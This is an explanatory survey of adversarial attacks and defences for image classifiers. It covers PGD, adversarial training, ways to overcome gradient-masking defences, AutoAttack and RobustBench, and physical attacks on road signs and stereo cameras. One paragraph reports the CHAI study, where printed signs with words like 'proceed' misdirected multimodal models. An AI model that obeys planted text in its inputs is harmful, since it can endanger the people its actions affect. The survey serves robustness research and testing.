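Networks can also be too insensitive. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) report that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered so that its correct label changes but the model's output doesn't. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr,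 Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change, so a model whose output stays the same under every change of up to 20 pixels will still classify it as a 3.

Adversarial training can encourage this error. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.35, and the training budget is 0.4. Training labels every perturbed image within the budget as a 3, including the one that now shows a 5. The better the model learns to give all these images the same label, the more likely it is to misclassify that one.

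*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a defence that turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying the digit. Grey noise of up to 0.4 on a black background disappears, which makes the model very robust in the ℓ∞ norm. But a new pen stroke in grey at 0.4 also disappears, even though a person can see it.

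To find such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test digit towards that match within the budget. They made 100 examples for each budget, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

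The table shows how often the automatic attack succeeded and how often three models agreed with people on digits whose human label had changed. The PGD model was adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Binary-ABS is a defence that thresholds its input.

| Change to the digit | Attack success | Ordinary network | PGD model | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
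| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Hand editing raised the success rate to 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The percentages for the models rest on small sets of images, and the first and last rows go beyond the changes that the PGD model had trained to resist. Still, both defended models agreed with people less often than the ordinary network in every row. (The 2019 paper gives the same 55% and 21%, and the two papers share all five authors, so they don't count as independent evidence.)

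A robustness certificate doesn't solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, which is the wrong behaviour when the digit has changed.

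A model can be this insensitive and still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains only clean, centred ones. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image helps to identify an 8, even after an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training to discourage models from relying on such shortcuts. The resulting models agreed with people more often, though those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

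### Human accuracy on attacked photographs

An MNIST budget of 0.4 is unusually large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Their best network classified 73.71% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack and misclassified the other 2,629. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images, then the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions.

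The three people's average accuracy was about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, about 25 points lower than on the clean images. GPT-4 scored 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked test images, close to the level at which their scaling curves flatten out. This estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody tested.

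Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer fitted their original labels. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack seems to have produced a picture of something else. The rest were ambiguous. Some may have been unclear before the attack, since the raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions.

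The three raters are a small sample and hardly neutral, since they belong to the research team. The count of 727 also doesn't show how many images an attacker could make invalid, because AutoAttack was trying to fool the network. An attack aimed at human judgement might find more. The choice of network also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which adversarial images made on robust networks fooled people more easily than those made on ordinary networks.

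### Robust networks away from the training images

If robust networks respond to changes that people also notice, they might sort images into categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using 1,008 artificial images. For pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image.

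None of the four networks used to make the images agreed with participants clearly more often than the others, with rates between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be about 50%, because the two networks compared on each image always disagreed and every human answer matched exactly one of them. A single network could still have scored much higher, as one did in a simulation where people's choices followed its predictions and it reached at least 85%.

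A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, although a sample of 17 could reveal only a strong relationship. These results are consistent with the networks' measured robustness, since the images weren't small perturbations of photographs. Adversarial training keeps a network's predictions stable near its training images, but does little to determine where the network draws boundaries between classes elsewhere.

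### What a fixed budget can stand for

No single limit on the size of a change separates the changes that matter from those that don't. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A model whose output stays the same under every change of that length would give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch image, but testing only smaller changes would leave out some harmless ones.

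A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Anyone could then classify a new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

A perturbation budget is therefore a poor substitute for "no visible change", and the meaning of a failure within it depends on the budget's size. At 1/255 on the bird photographs, almost every failure is a fault in the network. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 1,902 of the 2,629 failures (72%) were still faults by Bartoldson and colleagues' standard, but the other 28% were not clearly the network's mistakes. That share may grow as networks improve and stop failing on the easier images. On MNIST at 0.4, a model can be marked wrong for giving the answer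 that people would give.

Testers can reduce the problem by reporting accuracy at several perturbation budgets and asking people to relabel the attacked images. Someone who must choose one of ten classes will be right a tenth of the time by guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that adds a "Cannot tell" button so that lucky guesses don't count as recognition.

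## Benchmarks of attacks and defences

Even with a fixed perturbation budget, a network's score depends on how well testers search within it. The adversarially trained network of 2014, for example, resisted one-step attacks much better than stronger ones. Researchers have since developed stronger searches, trained networks against them, and agreed on rules for comparing the results.

### Projected gradient descent

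Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) was a strong enough search to serve for both attack and training. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker:

1. starts from a random point within the budget around the image;
2. computes the input gradient there and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss;
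3. moves any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit;
4. repeats the gradient step and the correction a fixed number of times.

In symbols, each round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓLoss(xₜ, y))),

where Π stands for the correction, or projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and moved each pixel by 2 levels at a time. A pixel that starts at its original value of 100 and always moves up reaches 108 after four rounds and stays there.

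Small steps help when the loss is curved. Suppose that brightening one pixel by δ levels changes the loss by 0.06δ − 0.01δ². The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 8 brightens the pixel by all 8 levels. This overshoots the peak and lowers the loss by 0.16. PGD with a step of 2, starting from the original image, moves the pixel to δ = 2 and then to δ = 4, where the slope is negative, so it then alternates between 2 and 4. Both points raise the loss by 0.08, close to the maximum of 0.09 at δ = 3.

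### Training as a minimisation over a maximisation

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max Loss(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters θ. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD, holds the perturbations fixed, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, but this method uses only attacked ones.

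Holding the perturbations fixed ignores how they would change with the parameters, a limitation that Goodfellow and colleagues had noted in their own method. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that this doesn't matter for a small update if the perturbation is the one that maximises the loss. If an image has only two possible perturbations, with losses of 3 and 1, a tiny change to the parameters can't raise the second loss above the first, so the worst-case loss changes exactly as the first loss does. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

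They also tested whether PGD gets close to the maximum loss. For several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

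"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An MNIST network trained the same way, with a budget of 0.3, reached 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% when the attacker took 100 steps and tried 20 starting points. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

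### Why training on one-step attacks failed

When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks learned to classify those examples correctly but had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces only one perturbation per image, at a corner of the allowed region. Training can make the loss low at that corner and leave it high elsewhere, as in the example of the single pixel. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so training on FGSM examples works.

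Later measurements show how suddenly FGSM training stops working as the perturbation budget grows. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM at a budget of 2/255 had 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks. At 12/255, they classified 80.23% of clean images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. Starting FGSM from a random point did not prevent the collapse at 12/255, though two more elaborate one-step methods kept 30% and 32% accuracy under attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar collapse for FreeAT, another fast form of adversarial training. FreeAT's accuracy under attack was 40.23% at 8/255 and zero at 16/255, where training with ten PGD steps gave 22.29%.

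A tester who looked only at clean accuracy, or at accuracy under FGSM, would miss the failure completely.

### Defences that hid the gradient

A network can also resist PGD through gradient masking, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient even though damaging perturbations still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design masks gradients and developed a way to overcome each of three causes of the masking.

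Some defences process the input with a step that has no usable derivative, such as rounding every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A slight change to a pixel value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough to guide the attack.

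Other defences use randomness. They might resize or crop each image differently every time, so a gradient computed for one crop is of little use for the next. To get around this, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Others run a long optimisation to clean up the image before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the iterations. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of new variables, so that there is no need to differentiate through the loop.

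Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, each within the perturbation budget its designers had chosen. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. For three of the seven, these figures leave out the adversarial training that the designers had proposed to add. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% at about half the perturbation budget. The sample is small, but it includes every such defence at a leading conference, and the designers had all tested their defences against white-box attacks.

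The paper lists checks for whether a test has gone wrong. One-step attacks shouldn't beat iterative ones, and black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones, since the white-box attacker has every option the black-box attacker has. Random sampling shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses. A larger budget should make an attack more successful, and an unlimited one should always succeed. Mądry and colleagues give an example of a result that fails the last check. An earlier defence had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image the same uniform grey.

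Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search may find more adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. They therefore recommend adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for the particular defence.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise and time, and the results are hard to compare. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks all models using the same automatic test and accepts adaptive attacks as a supplement. The main tests use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Another test uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

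The automatic test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence:

- PGD with automatically chosen step sizes, using the ordinary training loss;
- the same search with a loss based on differences between the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer to a chosen class;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradients.

The second loss is designed for very confident networks. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 doesn't change its answers, but it can shrink the gradient of the ordinary loss almost to zero. The second loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of 100 cancels out.

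Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. Suppose a network classifies 9,300 of 10,000 clean images correctly, and the four attacks cause errors on 1,700, 100, 40 and 10 of these in turn. The network still classifies 7,450 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 74.5%. Averaging the accuracy under separate attacks would be misleading. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image.

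Croce and colleagues exclude from their ranking models whose gradients are generally zero, models that give random answers, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. These restrictions match the causes of hidden gradients fairly closely. Entrants must also publish a description of their method and share the trained network, so that the organisers can repeat the test. If anyone finds an attack that lowers a score, the ranking shows the lower figure.

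AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a permitted model. The designers of one defence had reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues attributed more than ten percentage points of the drop to Square Attack, which suggested masked gradients. Running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when its black-box attack finds more than a few errors that the white-box attacks missed.

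The choice of test can also matter a good deal for permitted models. One of the elaborate one-step methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues say the difference between AutoAttack and a 40-step PGD attack with a better loss is usually only about one point.

### The best scores and what raised them

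*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the RobustBench results in July 2026. The best ImageNet model classified 78.80% of clean images and 62.12% of attacked ones correctly. The best CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% and 75.28%, so an attacker could still make about one in five of its correct answers wrong. The table shows some of the steps towards the CIFAR-10 figure, at a budget of 8/255.

| Date | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
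|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues (20-step PGD, not AutoAttack) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| October 2020 | Larger network with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | The same, with improved data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024, still first in July 2026 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |

All of these models use adversarial training. In 2021, Croce and colleagues observed that the leading entries were still variants of Mądry's method, with extra data, early stopping and averaged weights. Synthetic images then became the main source of extra data. Researchers trained image generators on CIFAR-10 and produced up to 50 million new images. By 2023, the record was 71.07%.

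Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure what each ingredient contributes. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with

Loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones. For their second-best generator, the fit puts E at 0.56, and for a perfect one at 0.48. The formula predicted the losses well for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

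According to the fit, when the synthetic images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so with a hundred times more computation, both the number of parameters and the number of images should increase roughly tenfold. By this standard, a leading 2023 network with 267 million parameters was too large and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their record of 73.71% came from a much larger training run.

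The fit levels off near the estimated human accuracy of about 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network tested needed. The exact number is unreliable because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the data, for one family of networks on one dataset. There is better support for the weaker conclusion that scaling up this method takes far more computation to gain a few percentage points of accuracy.

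*MeanSparse* (2024) has already exceeded the 73.71% with a method that takes less compute. The method starts with an adversarially trained network and, before each activation function, replaces values close to a channel's average with the average itself. If a channel averages 2 and the band extends 0.1 on each side, 1.95 and 2.08 both become 2, so an attacker gains nothing from small changes within the band. The record-holding network has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and is probably a modified version of it. The gain of 1.6 points shows that the scaling fit describes one training recipe, not a limit on all methods. The derivative is zero within the band, which could cause gradient masking, so the gain needs to be checked with attacks designed for MeanSparse. No CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list dates from after 2024.

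### Cheaper training for small budgets

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per update takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids the PGD search. For any one input, a rectified linear unit layer acts like removing a single direction. For the values z = (3, −4), the layer outputs (3, 0), which is z with its component along v = (0, 1) removed. When several values are negative, v combines their directions. The network already computes these vectors when it processes an image, and multiplying them by the weights of the earlier layers gives a few directions in the image to which the network may be especially sensitive. Training then penalises the network's response along those directions.

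The attack does seem to depend on these directions. When Johnson and Rim removed them from adversarial perturbations on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. Their training takes 8.7 times less computation than training with 40 PGD steps and gives equal robustness to perturbations up to 1.2% of an image's ℓ2 length. PGD training is better against larger perturbations. For a typical digit, 1.2% is an ℓ2 length of about 0.1, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows up to 8.4. The method therefore works only where the network is nearly linear, and it is unlikely to raise RobustBench scores. Johnson and Rim defend the small budget by arguing that conventional budgets have grown well past the point where people notice the perturbations.

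### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras, one of Mądry's coauthors, and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classifiers may have to be less accurate on clean data. The earlier example of two measurements illustrates the argument. The second measurement's averages in the two classes are only 0.2 apart, so an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 can make the second one point to the wrong class on average. The attack lowers the accuracy of the best classifier, which uses both measurements, from 92% to 44%. A classifier that ignores the second measurement drops only from 84% to 79%. More training examples don't help on data like these, because the second measurement is informative unless an attacker changes it.

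Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in the standard image datasets, images of different classes are further apart than twice the usual budget. A classifier could be both accurate and robust on those images by giving every point within the budget of an image the same label as that image. This proves that such a classifier exists for the images in the dataset, but not that training can find one that also works on new images.

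The history of the CIFAR-10 record counts against a fixed exchange rate, since clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to over 93% while robust accuracy rose by nearly 30 points. But adversarial training still has a cost. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones, and found these average shortfalls in percentage points:

| Test | Robust models | Behind ordinary training of a similar architecture | Behind the best ordinary model |
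|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Comparing robust models with ordinary models of similar architecture is more informative than comparing them with the best ordinary models, which differ from them in much besides adversarial training. The matching is rough, though, because about half of the pairs use a related architecture where no figure exists for the exact one. Exact matches alone still show gaps of 4 to 14 points. Many robust models also had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, so the true gap may be larger. Only two robust models beat their matched counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

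In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) looks for the trade-off in a network's last layer. An ordinary last layer multiplies the network's internal features by a weight vector for each class. Wang compares this with a distance rule, which chooses the class whose average feature vector, or prototype, is nearest. In a ResNet-50, the features make an average angle of 67 degrees with the weight vector of the correct class. If all the vectors have length 1, changing the features by 0.1 along the weight vector alters the score by 25%. With the distance rule, the corresponding angle is 74 degrees, and a change of the same size alters the distance by at most 8%. Wang concludes that the ordinary layer's sensitivity both helps it tell similar classes apart and makes it easier to attack.

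Smaller percentage changes can't make the distance rule more robust than an ordinary last layer with the same features and vectors, because the two rules give the same answers once the ordinary layer adds a particular constant to each class's score. The squared distance from features z to a prototype w is ‖z‖² − 2z·w + ‖w‖², and ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest z·w − ½‖w‖², where −½‖w‖² is the added constant. Wang did find that an ordinarily trained network with the distance rule kept much more accuracy under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. This may be because training with distances produces different features, or because the attack works less well on distance scores. Wang also combines the two rules in an add-on for adversarially trained networks, and warns that the add-on obscures gradients and can change its answer abruptly.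 Wang tests it by attacking several substitute models, including the original network, and reports that it still improves robustness.

### The dispute over a fixed budget

A common test was needed to show which defences worked. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of almost every model that Croce and colleagues examined, and the ranking showed that adversarial training held up while most other defences did not. They describe resistance to small perturbations as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Among the models they collected, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on blurred or noisy images and on photographs from other sources. However, most models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were underconfident, and they were worse at recognising images that belonged to none of their classes.

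The benchmark's fixed ℓ∞ budget rewards resistance to only one kind of change, and Athalye and colleagues note that training on ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited protection against perturbations measured in another norm. Its ban on random answers also excludes randomised smoothing, even though that method provides a robustness certificate. For ordinary networks, the test is too severe to be informative, since AutoAttack reduces nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore uses weaker attacks to compare many image classifiers. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment, since real attackers need not keep to these budgets.

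Despite these objections, the ranking can still identify weak defences. A model that loses all its accuracy at 8/255 is sensitive whatever one thinks of the budget, and the difference between 46% and 75% is far too large to be an artefact of the test. Small differences at the top are less reliable. Excluding the images that their raters judged invalid would raise the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 79.49%, a larger increase than the rise in the CIFAR-10 record since 2023.

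## Tests on physical objects and deployed systems

RobustBench attacks change an image after the camera has recorded it, and can set each pixel separately within the perturbation budget. An attacker outside the laboratory usually controls only an object in front of the camera. A sticker on a road sign covers different pixels in every frame as a car approaches, and the colours the camera records depend on the printer, the weather and the time of day. The attacker often has only black-box access to the model, which is one part of a larger system that may combine the model's output with earlier frames, a map or another sensor before it acts.

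A successful attack can therefore mean fooling a model that researchers run in isolation, a product that people can buy, or a working system whose wrong output leads to an action such as braking. News reports often fail to distinguish these cases. PCtipp's *Computer-Vision-Systeme sind manipulierbar* introduces an attack called RisingAttacK with two hypothetical examples, a self-driving car that misses pedestrians and an X-ray machine that gives false diagnoses. In the paper behind the article, Thomas Paniagua, Chinmay Savadikar and Tianfu Wu (2025) altered image data to fool four image classifiers.

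### Designing a pattern for many views

A pattern that fools a model in one photograph often fails when the camera moves. Attackers deal with this by simulating many views while they design the pattern. They look for the pattern δ that solves

max over δ of the average, over views t, of Loss(t(x, δ), y),

where t(x, δ) is the picture of object x carrying the pattern, as seen from view t. A program draws a distance, an angle and a brightness at random, renders the picture and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern. It averages the gradients from many such views before each step. (Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging against defences that alter each image at random.)

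Suppose pattern A always works from straight ahead but only 10% of the time from nine other positions, while pattern B works 70% of the time from all ten. An attacker who optimised for the frontal view would choose A, which succeeds 19% of the time overall. One who optimised the average success rate over all ten views would choose B. The resulting success rate mixes two kinds of sensitivity, worst-case for the pattern and average-case for the viewing conditions.

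In 2017, Athalye and three colleagues used this method to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle. An ImageNet classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82% of photographs. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) notes that flat patches work poorly over a wide range of angles and distances, and instead covers the whole surface of a vehicle with a pattern.

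### Stickers on stop signs

Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) applied the method to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They limited the changes to chosen areas of the sign, penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce, and optimised over both real photographs and simulated changes. They made white-box attacks on two small networks they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN classified 91% of its American test signs correctly, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, classified 95.7% of its test signs correctly.

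The researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, up to 40 feet away, then filmed some of the signs from a moving car. The table shows how often the network classified the signs as speed limit signs, the wrong answer they had chosen.

| Alteration | Network | Photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern on a full-size poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
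| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The stickers are easy to see, so the perturbation isn't small in the ℓ∞ sense. The correct answer stays the same because anyone can still read the word STOP. The result applies only to the two models tested. They received pictures of the sign already cropped from the scene, and no car acted on their outputs.

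A car first has to find the sign, using a detector that searches the whole scene. Jiajun Lu and colleagues pointed this out in 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, after two common detectors recognised signs from an early version of the experiment. In 2018 Eykholt's group attacked a detector directly. Outdoors, YOLOv2 missed a stop sign covered by their poster in 72.5% of video frames and one with stickers in 63.5%. This shows that a detector is also vulnerable to an attack designed for it, but it is weak evidence about the software in a particular car.

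### Commercial sign recognition

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) took published attacks that had worked on research models and tried them on the sign recognition in commercially available cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system. Most did not work on the commercial systems, and the overall success rate was far lower than the earlier papers would suggest.

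Some of this is the usual difficulty of transfer, but Wang and colleagues identify another likely cause. Many of the products keep a recognised sign in memory and display it until the car has passed its location. An attacker can therefore hide a stop sign only by preventing the system from recognising it in any frame.

Suppose an attack hides a road sign in 95% of frames, the car records 40 frames as it approaches, and the detector's failures in different frames are independent. The chance of hiding the sign in all 40 frames is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. A paper that counted frames would report a 95% success rate for the same attack. Consecutive frames look alike, so the failures aren't independent and the true chance could be higher than 13%, but a per-frame success rate can still exaggerate the threat.

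The same memory helps an attacker who wants to make the car detect a sign that doesn't exist. If a fake sign is recognised in only 5% of frames, the chance that it is recognised in at least one of the 40 is 87%. A system that waits for several matching frames would be harder to fool. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues find that memory makes it harder to hide real signs and easier to plant fake ones. These results come from tests on products. A false reading on a car's display can mislead the driver, but it doesn't show that the car would run a stop sign.

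Written commands on signs can also mislead models. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* covers *CHAI*, a study in which researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University used signs with words such as "proceed" to misdirect general-purpose models that process both text and images. The attack succeeded in 81.8% of the driving tests, and the team also tried printed signs against a small robot vehicle. As MotorBox notes, cars on sale use different and often more specialised vision systems, so the study doesn't show that they are vulnerable.

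Outsiders may never learn whether a manufacturer has fixed a weakness. According to *Study*, a heise online article about attacks on thermal cameras for vehicles, researchers at the University of Florida alerted some camera makers. Sara Rampazzi, who led the researchers, expected no reply because the companies generally keep their algorithms secret.

### Stripes that change the apparent distance

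Rampazzi's group has also studied stereo cameras, which judge distance from two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears shifted between the two pictures, and a distant one hardly at all. If the lenses are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object whose image shifts by d pixels is at a depth of

Z = fB/d.

With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means a depth of 10 metres. The software finds the shift by comparing small areas of the two pictures and choosing the best match.

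Stripes create several matches that look equally good. If they repeat every 10 pixels in this example, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels, which correspond to depths of 15 and 7.5 metres, fit about as well as 30. On a flat surface facing the camera, the ratios between these depths are the same at any distance, because the shift and the stripe spacing shrink by the same factor as the object moves away. The attack therefore has some resistance to changes in distance even if the attacker doesn't simulate many views.

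Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over the depth that stereo vision estimates from two pictures. They traced the weakness to how cameras sample a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the pictures. These presumably introduce small errors that can make a false match score slightly better than the true one. The attack worked on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo vision with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

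The attack also worked on two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, it made an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

In a driving test, half a second of attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, using a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test facility. The attack also worked at up to 40 km/h in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving test is stronger evidence than a misread photograph because the error led to an action, but it used a research vehicle, not a car on sale.

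*DoubleStar* had already described how to make ZED and RealSense cameras detect obstacles that weren't there by shining two light sources at them. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' attack on the same brands changes the apparent distance of a real obstacle and needs only a regular pattern. Rampazzi points out that such a pattern, for example on a fence, could cause the same error without an attacker.

Other experiments suggest that repetition alone is often not enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simply repeated texture had almost no effect, and the model estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The attack became much stronger when the researchers left regular gaps between the repeated textures. This result is compatible with the earlier finding because the experiments used different patterns, models and ways of presenting the patterns. Together, they suggest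 that an ordinary fence will fool a stereo camera only if its spacing happens to be unfavourable.

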